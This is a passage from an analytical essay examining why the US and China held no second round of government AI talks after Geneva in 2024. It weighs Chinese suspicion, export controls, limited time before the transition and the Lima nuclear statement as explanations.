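Sullivan attributed much of the difficulty to Chinese attitudes when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times. He said Chinese officials naturally see any American initiative that would limit a capability "as being a trap". He believed that Xi and Wang accepted the need for some cooperation, but that their urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and they expected a long process. He also said Chinese leaders were less preoccupied with artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), so they found American warnings about loss of control "a bit abstract".

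Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, was more skeptical than Sullivan. He told the same newspaper that he doubted Chinese claims to be uninterested in AGI and unaware of its risks. He thought China was behind because its companies lacked computing power, not because it had chosen a different goal. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* is closer to Sullivan's view, and describes AGI as less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers.

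Chinese sources support the claim that Beijing was suspicious more clearly than the claim that it lacked interest. Soon after the Geneva talks, Geopolitechs described several expert discussions held in China and abroad. Most Chinese experts cared mainly about their country's right to develop AI and how far US export controls would go. Some thought China was already ahead on regulation. Its companies had to watermark AI output, check that their training data was legal and evaluate safety, while the United States relied on voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not survive the election. Geopolitechs concluded that the Chinese government and companies had little confidence in Washington's will or ability to regulate. Anyone who held that view in August 2024 had little reason to hurry into another session with an administration in its last months.

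More recent comments make Sullivan's remark about a trap credible, though none of them was meant to explain the events of autumn 2024. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments and rules that the United States defined alone, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026), a newsletter by the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV had warned before the 2026 talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made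 officials wary of any deal that might lock the country into second place.

Sullivan's claim about urgency is harder to reconcile with the public record, because the White House gave little sign of hurry in August or November. He was responsible for the American side of this diplomacy, so he has a reason to remember China as the reluctant party. Even if he is right, low urgency would explain a slow process better than a refusal.

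### Export controls

Export controls came up again in August, and neither government reported any change in position. Wang called on the United States to stop suppressing Chinese technology. Sullivan replied, according to the White House readout, that Washington would continue to prevent advanced American technology from being used against US security.

One conceivable way out was for the United States to relax its chip controls in exchange for Chinese commitments to stronger AI safety measures. Singer calls this "chips for safety" and writes that it was rejected in 2024, but doesn't say who proposed it or whether it came up in Geneva. US officials had said before Geneva that technology protection was not up for negotiation. Sullivan told The Wire China in 2026 that the administration considered computing power central to any advantage in AI and wanted a significant lead in it. Giving up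 part of that lead for promises that were hard to verify would have defeated the purpose of the controls.

Chinese officials also had some reason to see chip controls and AI safety as one subject. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of US policy, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. While an American delegate could regard the Geneva talks and the chip rules as separate policies, a Chinese delegate could see both as part of the same effort to decide how far China's AI industry would advance.

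This explanation has limits, because the chip controls did not rule out official contact, even on AI. Washington tightened them in October 2023, four weeks before Woodside, and Xi still agreed to AI talks. They were also in force during the Geneva talks, the theater commander call and the Lima summit.

The next major US restrictions came too late to explain why no session was held in the autumn. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of more chipmaking equipment and of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, and added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced worldwide limits on exports of advanced AI chips and the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI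 system. These measures could have ended any remaining chance of a session, but by December officials had already let three months pass without announcing one. Beijing may have expected new rules. In May 2024 the RSIS commentary on Geneva cited a Reuters report that Washington might extend its controls to advanced AI models. The two governments still renewed their science and technology agreement for five years on 13 December, in a narrower form that covered basic research and left out AI.

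Later events are consistent with the export-control explanation. When Trump and Xi revived the AI talks in May 2026, chip controls were absent from their summit, partly because Beijing felt less need for relief as China became more self-sufficient, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). But Washington had also reportedly approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, and Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed both governments, so it is not possible to tell how much of the change was due to chips. The controls gave Beijing a good reason to expect little from a second round, but nobody has produced evidence that it refused to set a date because of them.

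### Whether there was enough time

The dates below show how quickly the two governments had organised similar contacts.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Woodside summit to the Geneva talks | 181 |
| Bangkok meeting of January 2024 to the Geneva talks | 108 |
| Geneva talks to China's announcement of a second round | 106 |
| Announcement of a second round to the US election | 69 |
| Announcement of a second round to the end of the Biden administration | 145 |
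| Woodside summit to the theater commander call | 300 |

Organising the Geneva talks took 181 days, longer than the 145 days left in Biden's term after 28 August, but a second session should have been quicker to arrange because the officials had met and the format existed. The 108 days between the Bangkok meeting and Geneva are a better guide, because by Bangkok the two governments had already agreed to hold talks and could name a season. At that pace, a second round would have taken place around 14 December, during the US presidential transition. Even that date is optimistic, because neither government named a season in August.

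The theater commanders held their call within two weeks of Sullivan's visit, but it had taken 300 days to arrange. Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside to restore that contact, and the August meetings dealt only with the last step. The call's timing therefore doesn't show that there was enough time to arrange a second round of AI talks. The call also needed only two commanders and a video link, whereas the Geneva talks had brought together officials from nine government and party bodies to discuss a subject whose boundaries the two sides did not agree on. The call does show that the political atmosphere in September was good enough for the two governments to carry out a plan that was ready, which the AI talks probably weren't.

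The election made a late session less attractive. After 5 November, Chinese officials would have been meeting an American team with eleven weeks left in office. Beijing still did business with the outgoing administration in Lima and on the science agreement, but both were complete once the two sides had agreed a text. A second round of AI talks was supposed to lead to more work, which the Biden team would not have been there to do. Lack of time therefore explains fairly well why no session was held from November onwards, but not why none was held in September or October, when officials could at least have announced a date.

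The period after 20 January 2025 needs a different explanation. Asia Society argues that the Geneva channel did not survive the transition because generalist diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it. No American institution had both the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to negotiate about them, so when those officials left, no permanent institution was responsible for the work.

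### Whether the Lima statement took its place

Officials may have put their effort into the nuclear statement instead of a second round. The evidence is mostly timing, since the two governments were negotiating the statement in the same months in which they failed to arrange the talks. Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the planned talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in 2026, also mentions in passing that the two sides launched a working group in 2024 on "nuclear command and control issues". If so, some officials had a separate channel for the nuclear question and did not need another round like the one in Geneva. But Kimmel does not give exact dates or name the group's members.

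None of the participants quoted in 2026 says that anyone postponed the AI talks to concentrate on the nuclear statement. Officials had also worked on both at once in the spring, before Geneva. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* describes the Lima statement as a product of the Geneva dialogue. At most, the statement gave Biden a result on AI from his last meeting with Xi, which may have made the lack of a second session matter less to the White House.

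### What a second session might have achieved

There are good reasons to doubt that another meeting in late 2024 would have produced much. Singer, who supported new talks in 2026, describes a serious exchange on extreme risks as "previously impossible". He points out that China has since invested more in AI safety and Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told *MAD problem* that China's stated concerns about AI safety are a performance meant "to make the Americans look bad".

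Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 dialogues on AI safety, to rate twelve possible subjects for government talks. The former officials thought most of them valuable but gave only nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix weaknesses in open source software a better than even chance of progress. The Track 2 participants were more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample was very small and recruited through professional contacts and referrals, but the difference is plausible because the former officials had seen earlier agreements with China fail. Kimmel also recalls that during the 2023 balloon crisis the Chinese military did not connect a call the US defence secretary tried to make on a telephone line set up for such emergencies.

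Defenders of regular talks do not expect each meeting to end in an agreement. Jeannette Chu, a former US diplomat in Beijing, told an Asia Society event that Washington can learn from talking to Chinese officials where China is going with AI and what its weaknesses are, Chow reported. This is a good argument for American participation, but it could reinforce the view of some Chinese commentators who suspect that safety exchanges are a ruse to obtain their country's technology.

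After seven years of Track 2 meetings between Brookings and Tsinghua University, Hass said in Brookings' *From Geneva* that progress is "very jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing before a sudden advance. Either side could accept that account, and the Lima statement fits it. But this kind of progress depends on the same people, or at least the same institutions, continuing to meet. A second round in September or October 2024 could have produced an agreed agenda for the next administration to inherit. By mid-December, the White House officials attending would have had about five weeks left in their jobs.
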